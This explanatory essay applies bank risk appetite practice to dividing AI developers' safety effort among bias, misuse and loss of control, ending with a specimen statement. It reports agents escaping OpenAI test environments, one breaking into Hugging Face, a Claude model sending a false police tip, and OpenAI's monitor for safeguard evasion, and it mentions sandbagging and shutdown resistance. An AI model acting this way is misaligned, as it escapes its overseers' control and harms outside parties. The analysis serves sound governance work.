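# Risk appetite frameworks for AI developers: dividing effort between frequent and catastrophic harms

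## What risk appetite means and what an AI developer has to divide

Risk appetite is the kinds and total amount of risk that an organisation chooses to accept in pursuit of its aims. Banks, insurers and many other companies set theirs out in a short statement and translate it into numbers that staff can check. They also assign taking, challenging and auditing risk to separate groups, an arrangement known as the three lines model. These practices developed around financial risk, but researchers have more recently proposed parts of them for companies that build advanced AI systems, whose products can cause several very different kinds of harm at once.

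Suppose a developer has trained a new model and plans to release it in eight weeks. It has one safety team and a fixed share of the company's computers. Some staff want to find out why the model rates the same job application lower when the applicant's name changes. Others want to prevent misuse, which is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system, such as running scams or breaking into hospital networks. A few want to watch how the model behaves when it works alone for days, because they are worried about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Any of these jobs could fill all eight weeks. The company will divide the time or move the date, whether or not it has a written rule for doing so.

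### Harms that can be counted and harms that cannot

Risk managers compare unlike harms by how likely and how severe each one is. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a risk management vocabulary, ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces without changes. It defines the level of risk as the combination of consequences and likelihood. Practitioners assess this level both before any safeguards (inherent risk) and after they are in place (residual risk). If 10,000 people a month try to write scam messages with a chatbot and a filter stops 9,500 of them, the inherent risk is 10,000 attempts and the residual risk is the 500 that get through. A developer that accepts risk is accepting the residual risk. According to the ISO vocabulary, residual risk can include risk that nobody has identified, and controls do not always have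 the effect their designers assumed.

The ISO definition of "likelihood" covers both a frequency, meaning a number of events in a given time, and a probability that somebody has estimated by judgement. A developer can measure the frequency of biased outputs. Every week, it can feed the model 100,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, and count how often the scores differ. Biased outputs are a frequent harm, meaning one that occurs often enough to be counted and is limited in size in each case. A catastrophic harm is very large in scale, often irreversible, and rare or unprecedented, so the developer can only estimate its probability by judgement.

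Misuse spans this whole range. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted over about eight months. They fall into seven areas, including scams and fraud, surveillance, cyber operations and biological misuse. Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases, so they show the range of misuse but not how common each kind is.

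Enforcement produces counts, but the number of bans is a poor measure of harm. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to company figures that the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000. Some of the banned users had presumably done nothing wrong, the company will have stopped others before anybody got hurt, and the figure omits the people it failed to catch.

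Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system on a catastrophic scale, but small episodes have occurred. In the summer of 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from OpenAI's test environments at least three times in three weeks. One of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards in those tests. In July, a Claude model that Anthropic had set to perform example tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The tip went into the spam folder. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists the episode. Critics in the industry blame many such events on lax security at the companies.

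One can count these episodes, but it is far from clear how to get from the count to the probability of a catastrophe. A higher count might reflect more capable models, more agents at work, or better detection. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. The chance of three years without one would be 97% if the yearly risk were 1%, and still 51% if the yearly risk were 20%. Models also change over three years, so the record of earlier models may not apply to later ones.

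Staff who work on bias can support their budget requests with data, while those who work on loss of control have to rely on arguments. A method for dividing effort has to work for both kinds of request.

### Where the tools come from

Enterprise risk management handles all of an organisation's risks together, whereas older practice left each one to its own department. Its best-known framework was published in 2004 by COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body funded by five American associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives. The framework was meant to help organisations protect and increase value for their stakeholders. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) summarises the revised version, which made risk part of choosing a strategy. Many companies had considered risk only after the strategy was settled. COSO lists better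 use of scarce resources among the benefits, and remarks that "every risk could be considered a request for resources". The developer's situation is much the same, since work on each risk would take up part of its eight weeks. ISO 31000, whose current edition dates from 2018, gives more general guidelines for organisations of any type.

Banks got their own version after the financial crisis of 2008. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial supervision for the G20 countries, was worried that institutions so large that governments could hardly let them fail had a reason to take more risk. In 2011 it found that few of them had a risk appetite framework that both the firm and its supervisors could act on and measure. A peer review in early 2013 called for guidance and common definitions, and the Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework*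 (2013) supplied them that November. The terms it defines include risk capacity, risk appetite, risk limits and risk profile.

### From a bank's capital to a single loan

Imagine a small bank with €1 billion in loans and €100 million in capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Its regulator requires it to keep at least €70 million. Risk capacity is the most loss an organisation could bear before it fails. For this bank it is about €30 million, since a bank that falls below the required minimum may not be allowed to carry on. (The Financial Stability Board also counts obligations to depositors and other customers among the constraints on capacity, so even for a bank the idea is not purely about the owners' money.)

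The bank's directors want to keep losses well below €30 million. They decide to lend to local firms, stay out of currency trading, and accept total losses of up to €8 million in a bad year. These decisions set the bank's risk appetite, which has to fit within its capacity.

Next they need a figure for loan losses alone. In *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*, their guide for COSO, Rittenberg and Martens (2012) describe a real lender that wanted to keep such losses at or below 0.25% of its loans and expected managers to take serious corrective action above 0.28%. For the imaginary bank, those percentages come to €2.5 million and €2.8 million, and the second figure is its risk tolerance for loan losses.

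A loan officer can do very little with the €2.8 million tolerance, because the officer controls the size of the next loan but not how many borrowers will fail next year. So the bank adds a risk limit, which is an operational boundary on something a team can measure and control. In this case, the bank lends no more than €1.5 million to any one borrower. If small loans lose €1 million in an ordinary year and one of the largest borrowers then fails, leaving nothing to recover, the total loss is €2.5 million, which is within the tolerance. If two fail, the total is €4 million, which exceeds the tolerance but is still within the bank's appetite and far from causing the bank to fail. The limit makes a breach of the tolerance unlikely but does not rule it out. The risk profile is the risk the bank is carrying on a given day, before and after safeguards, and managers compare it with all of these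 figures.

The standards have no agreed name for the third step. The 2004 framework, as quoted by Rittenberg and Martens, defines tolerance as the "acceptable level of variation relative to achievement of a specific objective". By that definition, the lender's tolerance would be the gap between 0.25% and 0.28%, and its appetite would be the firmer of the two boundaries. The ISO vocabulary defines tolerance as a readiness to bear residual risk, which is more an attitude than a number. The Financial Stability Board noticed that authors used the word in different ways and dropped it. Boultwood (2025), writing for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, defines tolerance as the specific maximum risk an organisation is willing to take. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also treats it as a level that should not be exceeded, preferably expressed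 as probability times severity over a period of time. From here on, risk tolerance means the measurable maximum of residual risk that an organisation accepts for one kind of harm.

### Whose loss it is

The comparison between banks and AI developers has one large weakness. A bank's risk appetite concerns its own capital first. Its losses can spread to others, as they did in 2008, but its shareholders bear them first, whereas most of the harm an AI developer can do falls on other people from the start. An applicant whom a model marked down will probably never find out, let alone sue, so the developer's accounts may show no loss. In a catastrophe, the developer can lose no more than the value of the company, however many people are harmed. Risk capacity, which sets the outer limit for a bank, therefore gives a developer hardly any guidance about the worst outcomes.

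Standards differ in the same way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writing safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. For AI, they give Guide 51 priority on content. They also leave out responses that do not themselves reduce harm, such as passing the risk to someone else. Insurance, for example, may protect the company from losses without preventing the harm.

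Rittenberg and Martens tell a story that shows what can happen under the first definition. A company ignored many health and safety rules because the fines were cheaper than compliance. They criticise it for overlooking the danger that the government would shut it down. Injured workers do not come into the criticism, and the two authors add that they have no preference for any particular level of appetite. An AI developer that copied this way of thinking could have a perfectly coherent risk appetite and still be a menace. The vocabulary of capacity, appetite, tolerance and limit remains usable, provided that the quantities in it are harms to people as well as losses to the firm. (Who may decide how much harm to others is acceptable is a separate question; Campos and colleagues would in principle leave it to regulators.)

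### What counts as effort

Effort means everything a developer can use to reduce harm: staff, compute, testing time, delayed releases and restrictions on use. Only some of it appears in a safety department's budget.

Safety monitoring can use a lot of compute. In August OpenAI introduced a system that monitors its most capable models for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get round safeguards. The estimated overhead was roughly 20% of the monitored models' inference compute (the computing used to run a trained model), according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). The system also takes up staff time, because someone has to be available at all hours to review alerts. OpenAI aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and the activity had to stop if nobody could dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within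 another 30 minutes.

OpenAI also gave up calendar time for safety. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. It had already slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the top level of cyber capability in its safety policy. Later in the year, ABC News reported, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

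Restricting use reduces revenue. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to a company stock market filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Strict enforcement would not eliminate all of that revenue, but Anthropic told investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth.

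These resources divide in different ways. An hour of an engineer's time or computer time spent on testing for bias can't also be spent on securing a test environment. Delaying a release by two weeks gives every team the same two weeks, but only teams with staff and computers available can use them. Some safeguards also reduce more than one risk. A monitor that detects a model copying passwords helps against both misuse and loss of control, because it works whether a criminal asked for the passwords or the model went after them unprompted. It does almost nothing about unfair scoring of job applications, because marking down an applicant looks like ordinary work.

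Efforts to reduce one harm can increase another. For example, a misuse filter might stop some scammers but introduce a new bias by blocking harmless questions more often when they are in a particular dialect.

This makes it hard to say what share of the effort each harm receives. Suppose the developer has ten safety engineers. Three test for bias, three build filters against misuse, and four build the monitor. The company can truthfully report that seven engineers work against misuse and four work against loss of control. Adding the three who work on bias gives a total of fourteen, because the four who build the monitor are counted twice.

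## What developers' safety frameworks cover and where effort goes now

Before a developer can divide its effort among harms, it needs a single list of the harms its models might cause, with one person accountable for each. The developer with ten safety engineers might list the head of its hiring product for unfair scoring of job applications, the head of account enforcement for scams, and the head of security for models that break out of their test environments. If the list has no name for biological weapons, the directors can see the gap before the release.

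No large developer is known to publish a list like this. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. They deal with most other harms outside these frameworks.

### Four documents from three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, and its research on societal impacts. It addresses numerical legal definitions of catastrophe in a separate document. Anthropic wants the policy to stay focused on the risks it ranks highest rather than expand to cover all of the company's obligations.

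OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the second document in May 2026, it called the first the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company has been rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* since August. OpenAI was still using it on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the framework's highest level of cyber capability.

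Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, covers severe risks and leaves the rest to Google's wider responsibility practices.

| Document | Harms in scope | How severe the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research in fields such as weapons and AI itself | "Catastrophic" in the plain meaning of the word, with no number |
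| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
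| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research or pursues aims nobody gave it | "Severe", with a lower level for some "significant" harms |

Unfair scoring of job applications is not in the table, and OpenAI mentions bias only in passing, as something it studies in its products. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve published frameworks. Two of them, from NVIDIA and Cohere, come a little closer to covering everyday harms because they put more stress on risks specific to particular uses.

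Developers may work on harms that their safety frameworks don't cover. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a report on community safety with new protections for teenagers, and another on disrupting what the company calls "false front" operations. But a director who wanted to compare that work with work on biological weapons would have to read documents that different teams wrote for different purposes, with no common unit of measurement.

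A decent argument for the split is that a framework covering every harm would be very long, and the rare, extreme harms might get lost among thousands of ordinary complaints. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in a footnote, saying it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Banks also write separate policies for loans, trading and computer failures, but a bank's risk appetite statement then covers all of them together. The AI developers have published no equivalent statement.

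### How a harm gets in

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must meet the company's definition of severe. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

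Unfair scoring of job applications does well on the measurement criterion, since the developer can run its 100,000 pairs every week, but it fails most of the other criteria. The harm in each case is small, employers discriminated long before 2021, and a company that finds the fault can correct it, at least for later applicants.

The tests also exclude some harms that could be enormous. A model that copied itself, gathered money and computers and resisted shutdown would be about as severe a threat as anything on the list. OpenAI puts this in a second tier of "research categories" because it thinks nobody yet understands the threat well enough to track it. The same tier includes models that deliberately underperform in safety tests or undermine their own safeguards. OpenAI promises research on all of these, and extra safeguards in some cases. But requiring a harm to be measurable is an awkward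 way to divide effort, because a harm that nobody can measure may need more work for that reason.

The severity threshold matters just as much, since a disaster that killed 200 people would count under OpenAI's governance framework but fall well short of the threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The lower threshold comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The Act counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so OpenAI's phrase "50 fatalities" is slightly narrower than the law. The Act also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

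Both the law and OpenAI's document refer to a single incident. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each. The victims lose $2 billion, twice the threshold, but in a million separate incidents, so the fraud probably doesn't count. Meta, however, included large-scale fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). So the same harm would go to the catastrophic-risk team at one company and to account enforcement at another.

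A severity threshold is useful for deciding which incidents a company must report to a government, but it is a poor way to divide effort because it settles part of the division before anyone has compared the harms. A $2 billion fraud, for example, is no less important when the losses are spread across many people.

Google DeepMind has begun to cover risks that fall between everyday and catastrophic harms. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described a version that concentrated on the most critical threats. An April 2026 update to the post added "tracked capability levels", which are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner, though these risks are still far more severe than everyday fraud. So far the levels exist for weapons and for models that might evade human control, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

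### Persuasion, out and in again

Persuasion shows how much the boundary depends on the developer drawing it. OpenAI made persuasion a tracked category in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and removed it in April 2025. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It cited its definition of severe harm but did not discuss the five tests individually. Propaganda usually works through many small exposures over a long time, and it would be very hard to trace thousands of deaths to a chatbot's arguments.

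OpenAI still planned to address the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would use its terms of service to restrict political campaigning and lobbying with its models, and would monitor use after release. OpenAI also said it would keep investigating influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. If all harms were on a single list, this one would still be there, but responsibility for it would have moved.

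Thirteen months later, persuasion returned under another name in OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, which lists "harmful manipulation" among its four categories and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The reason is probably legal, since the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among the four risks that its signatories must assess. The Preparedness Framework still leaves persuasion out, so only one of OpenAI's two current frameworks covers it.

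OpenAI has restored manipulation to its framework but has so far done little with it. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for its other three categories and sets out three tiers of capability for each. It has no tiers for manipulation, only a paragraph in which it admits that its work is at an early stage and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable, since a test can measure how well a model argues but not whether anyone is using it to run a manipulation campaign.

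Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and still describes the threshold as exploratory. It opposes expensive security for models that reach the threshold, arguing that manipulation does its damage more slowly and that society can build defences. The company has nevertheless done a good deal of testing for manipulation. According to its contents list, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, has about fifteen pages on manipulation, twelve on weapons and seven on cyberattacks. However, the subheadings in the chapter on safeguards against misuse name only cyberattacks and weapons. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, and a few large charts could account for some of the difference.

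OpenAI has not published how many people work on persuasion, so it is unclear whether that number rose, fell or stayed the same when the topic disappeared from the tables of contents in 2025 and returned in 2026.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of the commitments in companies' safety frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from a framework by Campos and colleagues, which draws on industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

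Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The assessors calculated that a framework matching the best mark any company earned on each criterion would still score only 54%. A developer with the median score could therefore triple it by copying the best parts of its competitors' frameworks.

Developers scored especially low on setting a risk tolerance. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and nearly all the others scored below 10%. Meta did well on one component because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area of risk. xAI gave numbers for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure) but set no tolerance for loss of control.

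None of the twelve companies stated a tolerance as probability combined with severity. OpenAI, for example, defines how bad an outcome must be to count as severe harm, but does not say whether it would accept a one-in-a-thousand or one-in-a-million chance of it. Similarly, a bank's loan officers could not apply a definition of "severe loss" as €30 million without knowing what probability of such a loss the bank would accept. No company documented how it had arrived at its tolerance, such as by consulting the public or outside experts.

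Nine of the twelve companies monitored only two to four areas of risk, and most did not explain why they had left others out. No company scored above 10% on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk. NVIDIA mentioned that it might test for emerging risks, and Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, hinted that attempts to break their models might reveal some. Companies with no process for adding to their list of harms will expand it only after an accident or a new law.

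The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises in public. Commitments also earn credit regardless of their quality, so a developer could define its thresholds clearly, set them far too high and still score well. The assessors acknowledge both problems. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, and that several of them wrote the earlier framework that the criteria are drawn from. It is best to read 18% as a score against one well-informed view of good practice, and to give little weight to small gaps between companies.

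Some scores are already out of date. The assessors scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. They also quote Google DeepMind as declining to set explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework describes when the company will accept that risk, but its test is whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", which gives little guidance.

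### Where the effort goes

No large developer is known to have published how it divides its safety staff, computing power or money among bias, misuse and loss of control. Anthropic promises resources for ambitious security research projects, and OpenAI describes a "risk-based approach" to allocating resources within information security, but neither company's document gives an amount.

The available figures measure narrower things. The 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring system applies only to the runs it covers, which Constantin reports now include all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. If those runs used a tenth of OpenAI's computers, the monitor would need the equivalent of another 2%, but nobody outside the company knows the real share. The revenue that Anthropic traced to rule-breaking customers does not show how many people enforce the rules.

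In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. A published share is evidence of how a developer divides its effort only if someone later checks where the resources went.

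Staff numbers are no clearer. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot confirm whether the team exists, so they are unlikely to be able to work out its share of the budget.

Effort is easier to trace through research papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability. It compared the research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing before release, and paid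 less attention to problems that arise once people are using a model, such as bias. The paper also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

This is evidence of a shift in published research, but not in total effort. Teams that ban scammers seldom write papers, so a count of papers will understate the work on frequent harms. The share of papers on a topic can also fall while the number rises. If a company published 10 papers on bias out of 40 one year and 12 out of 120 a few years later, the share would drop from 25% to 10%. Alignment work can also reduce frequent harms, because the same training that addresses catastrophic risks can teach a model to refuse to write a scam message.

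### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics have long suspected that talk of catastrophe caused the shift by drawing attention away from harms that are already happening. *Nature*'s editors made this complaint in June 2023. This matters for risk appetite because, if it is true, merely adding catastrophic harms to the list would take attention away from the people whom biased or fraudulent systems hurt today.

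Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

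That is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is much weaker evidence about companies, because a person can worry about two things at once but a company has to divide its engineers' hours between them. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so they could not show what happens to a budget after years of pressure from employees, investors and governments.

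Within a company, whether extra work on catastrophic harms reduces work on frequent ones depends on where the staff come from. Suppose three engineers work on bias. If the directors hire five more engineers to work on catastrophic harms, the bias team keeps all its staff, but if they reassign two of the three, the new work takes effort away from bias, as the critics say.

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded nine developers separately on current harms and on their safety frameworks. The grades give a rough check on whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to the present. If it regularly did, companies with good frameworks should have done badly on current harms, but mostly they did not. Anthropic had the best grade in both categories, a B-, and Mistral failed both. OpenAI,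 Meta and xAI did better on frameworks than on current harms, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did better on current harms. The other three, including Anthropic and Mistral, had the same grade for each.

But a company with more money or more conscientious managers may do better at everything, which could hide a trade-off within each company. Anthropic might have earned an A for current harms if it had worked less on preventing catastrophe. Finding out would require staffing and computing figures from the same company over several years, broken down by type of harm.

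## Writing the risk appetite statement

A developer that wanted one document to cover biased hiring scores, scams, biological weapons and runaway agents would have to write it from scratch. Banks have written risk appetite statements for well over a decade, and their supervisors have been specific about what those statements should contain.

The Financial Stability Board favors risk appetite statements that open with a short summary anyone involved can understand. The details may sit in several documents, as long as the directors can see the statement as a whole.

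The American standards are more detailed. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted "heightened standards" for those with at least $50 billion in assets. The OCC expects each of these banks to base its whole risk governance system on a written risk appetite statement.

### What supervisors ask for

The OCC expects a bank's board or its risk committee to review and approve the statement at least once a year, and sooner if the business changes a lot. The Financial Stability Board noticed that some boards only "received" or "noted" a statement that managers had already settled. Boards that approved the statement tended to understand it better, although directors who already understood risk may have been more likely to insist on approving it. For an AI developer, approval before each major release would make more sense than annual approval,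 because the next model may be able to do things that nobody considered at the last review.

A risk appetite statement needs both numbers and words. The firm should be able to turn the numbers into limits for each department, and to add the departments' figures into a total that the directors can compare with its appetite. A bank can do this because it measures nearly everything in money. An AI developer has no common unit for unfair job scores and deaths from a biological weapon, so it can set a maximum for each harm but would struggle to set a meaningful one for all of them together.

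The qualitative part of the statement should explain why the firm takes some risks and avoids others. It must also cover risks that are hard to quantify, such as unethical conduct. The Financial Stability Board wants some boundary or indicator even for these, so that somebody notices when they get worse. For loss of control, one indicator might be how many times a month agents try to get around their restrictions.

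The Board also asks firms to record the assumptions behind their plans. An AI developer might record the assumption that nobody can steal its model. If thieves copied the model, they could run it without the company's filters, and the directors would know at once that the statement needed rewriting.

The OCC expects banks to use their risk appetite statements in annual operating plans, approvals of new products, acquisitions and pay. An AI developer that plans to triple the number of agents working on its code next year should likewise budget for enough people to review the extra alerts. Pay matters because a head of product whose bonus depends entirely on releasing a model in eight weeks has a personal reason to dismiss a worrying test result as a fluke. When banks set pay for staff who take risks, the OCC wants them to consider how serious the problems found by risk managers and auditors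 were and how quickly the staff fixed them.

The statement also has to work in extreme conditions. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a bank that loses all its unsecured borrowing for up to a year. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a new way to get past its filters. In an ordinary week, about 2,500 people try to write scam messages with the imaginary chatbot, and the filter misses 5% of them, or 125. If the new method spreads online and the filter misses 40% until engineers fix it, 1,000 get through in a week. The directors should decide beforehand whether they would accept that or switch off a feature, because they will have little time to think when it happens.

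### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The American standards may soon apply to far fewer banks. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered institutions from 38 to eight, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). In the notice, the OCC complained of the standards' "extreme prescriptiveness" and asked whether it should revise the part on risk appetite statements or rescind the standards altogether. The $50 billion threshold was still in force in late August 2026, and the OCC's (2026) list of final rules as of 1 September includes no change to it.

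A smaller change has already taken effect. The standards used to require a bank's framework to cover eight kinds of risk, including reputation risk (OCC, 2023). The OCC removed reputation risk from the list in April 2026, through a rule that also stops supervisors from pressing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views (OCC, 2026).

The deletion shows why it is safer for an AI developer to list harm to people as its own category. A company that copied a bank's list of risks would probably file biased outputs under reputation, since they seldom cost the company money directly. If it later stopped tracking bad publicity, the harm would disappear from the statement while applicants went on losing jobs because of it.

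### Whether banks' statements shaped decisions

Supervisors have checked more than once whether risk appetite statements made any difference. In December 2010 the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of financial supervisors from ten countries, reported that firms had made progress on their risk appetite frameworks but had considerably more work to do (New York Fed, *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure*, 2010). Adding up risk data across a firm was particularly difficult. A bank that cannot tell how much its departments have lent in total to one borrower does not know whether it is within its risk appetite, however well it has written the statement.

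Hamilton (2010) reports that the same review found the most effective frameworks at firms whose directors were highly engaged and worked closely with the chief financial officer and the chief risk officer. Engaged directors also got the money and staff for the computer systems that risk reporting needed. This is a correlation among firms that supervisors chose to look at, and engaged directors may run a better bank in every respect, with or without a risk appetite statement.

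Just over two years later, in the peer review that prompted its principles, the Financial Stability Board (2013) examined how firms and national authorities had responded to the weaknesses that the crisis exposed. Many of the firms' best practices went beyond what national supervisors asked for. But very few firms could give clear examples of using their risk appetite framework in a strategic decision, according to The Global Treasurer's *FSB Calls for More Work on Risk Governance* (2013).

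That result is damning because the firms were answering their supervisors' questions and had every reason to give an example if they had one. A single abandoned merger or cancelled product would have been enough. Some decisions may have left no record, such as a deal that a manager never proposed because it obviously broke the rules. But a statement that really guided strategy should still have produced a few clear cases.

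The problem continued after the new guidance. PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017), a presentation of survey results from financial firms, describes practices as "markedly divergent" in applying the frameworks and connecting them with other management processes. So writing the statement seems to be easier than applying it. An AI developer should probably judge its draft by asking, for every sentence, which decision would have been different without it.

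### A specimen for an AI developer

Here is a short statement for the imaginary developer with ten safety engineers and plans to release a model in eight weeks. The company would publish a number with each tolerance the statement mentions.

> We accept that our models will sometimes treat people unfairly, but we will not offer a model for decisions about jobs, loans or housing while the measured gap in how it treats different groups exceeds our tolerance, even if competitors' models are worse. We accept that serving the public will lead to some fraud and other everyday misuse, but if the harm that gets past our safeguards exceeds our tolerance, we will restrict the features that criminals rely on, even if honest customers lose them too. We will not release a model that could help an amateur build a weapon capable of mass killing until independent testers have tried hard to bypass our safeguards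 and get that help, and failed. We accept only the small risk that they missed something. We accept some risk from AI systems that work on their own, both inside and outside the company, but we will not run one unless our monitoring has passed tests on systems at least as capable as that one and a person can stop it at any hour.

In week six, the bias team finds that the gap in hiring scores is above the tolerance and that a fix will take five weeks. Under the sentence on bias, the company can release the model in week eight for all other uses and keep it out of hiring until week eleven. Without that sentence, the head of the hiring product would probably ask to release on time and repair the model later.

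The clause about competitors rules out the familiar argument that employers would otherwise buy a worse model from someone else. On that view, what matters is marginal risk, the risk one developer's model adds to what other models and tools already create. The argument may well be right, and a company that believed it could write the opposite clause. With either clause, staff would know before the deadline whether they could rely on the argument.

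The sentence on everyday misuse stops the fraud team from judging its work only by the percentage of scams its filter stops. Suppose a new feature lets customers send messages in bulk, and scam attempts rise from 10,000 a month to 30,000. The filter still stops 95% of them, but 1,500 now get through instead of 500. If the tolerance is 1,000, the company has to limit bulk sending to customers whose identity it has checked, or improve the filter until it stops about 97%, which would let 900 through. Once scams are within the tolerance, the team can lend an engineer to another team. A team told to eliminate fraud could use every engineer in the company and still not finish.

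Suppose that in week seven the outside testers get useful instructions for making a dangerous virus in one of 300 attempts. Under the sentence on weapons, the company delays the release because a patient amateur can make 300 attempts in a few days, even though a product manager could describe the result as a 99.7% success rate. The company might instead release a version that refuses most questions about biology, and accept losing some customers who do research.

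The sentence on loss of control applies long before a release. For example, if a research team wants 500 agents to rewrite the company's training software over a long weekend, and the only engineer who knows how to shut them all down is about to go on holiday, the team must train a second engineer or wait until Tuesday. A policy that applied only to releases would not cover this run, even though agents with access to training software are among the more worrying ones to leave unsupervised.

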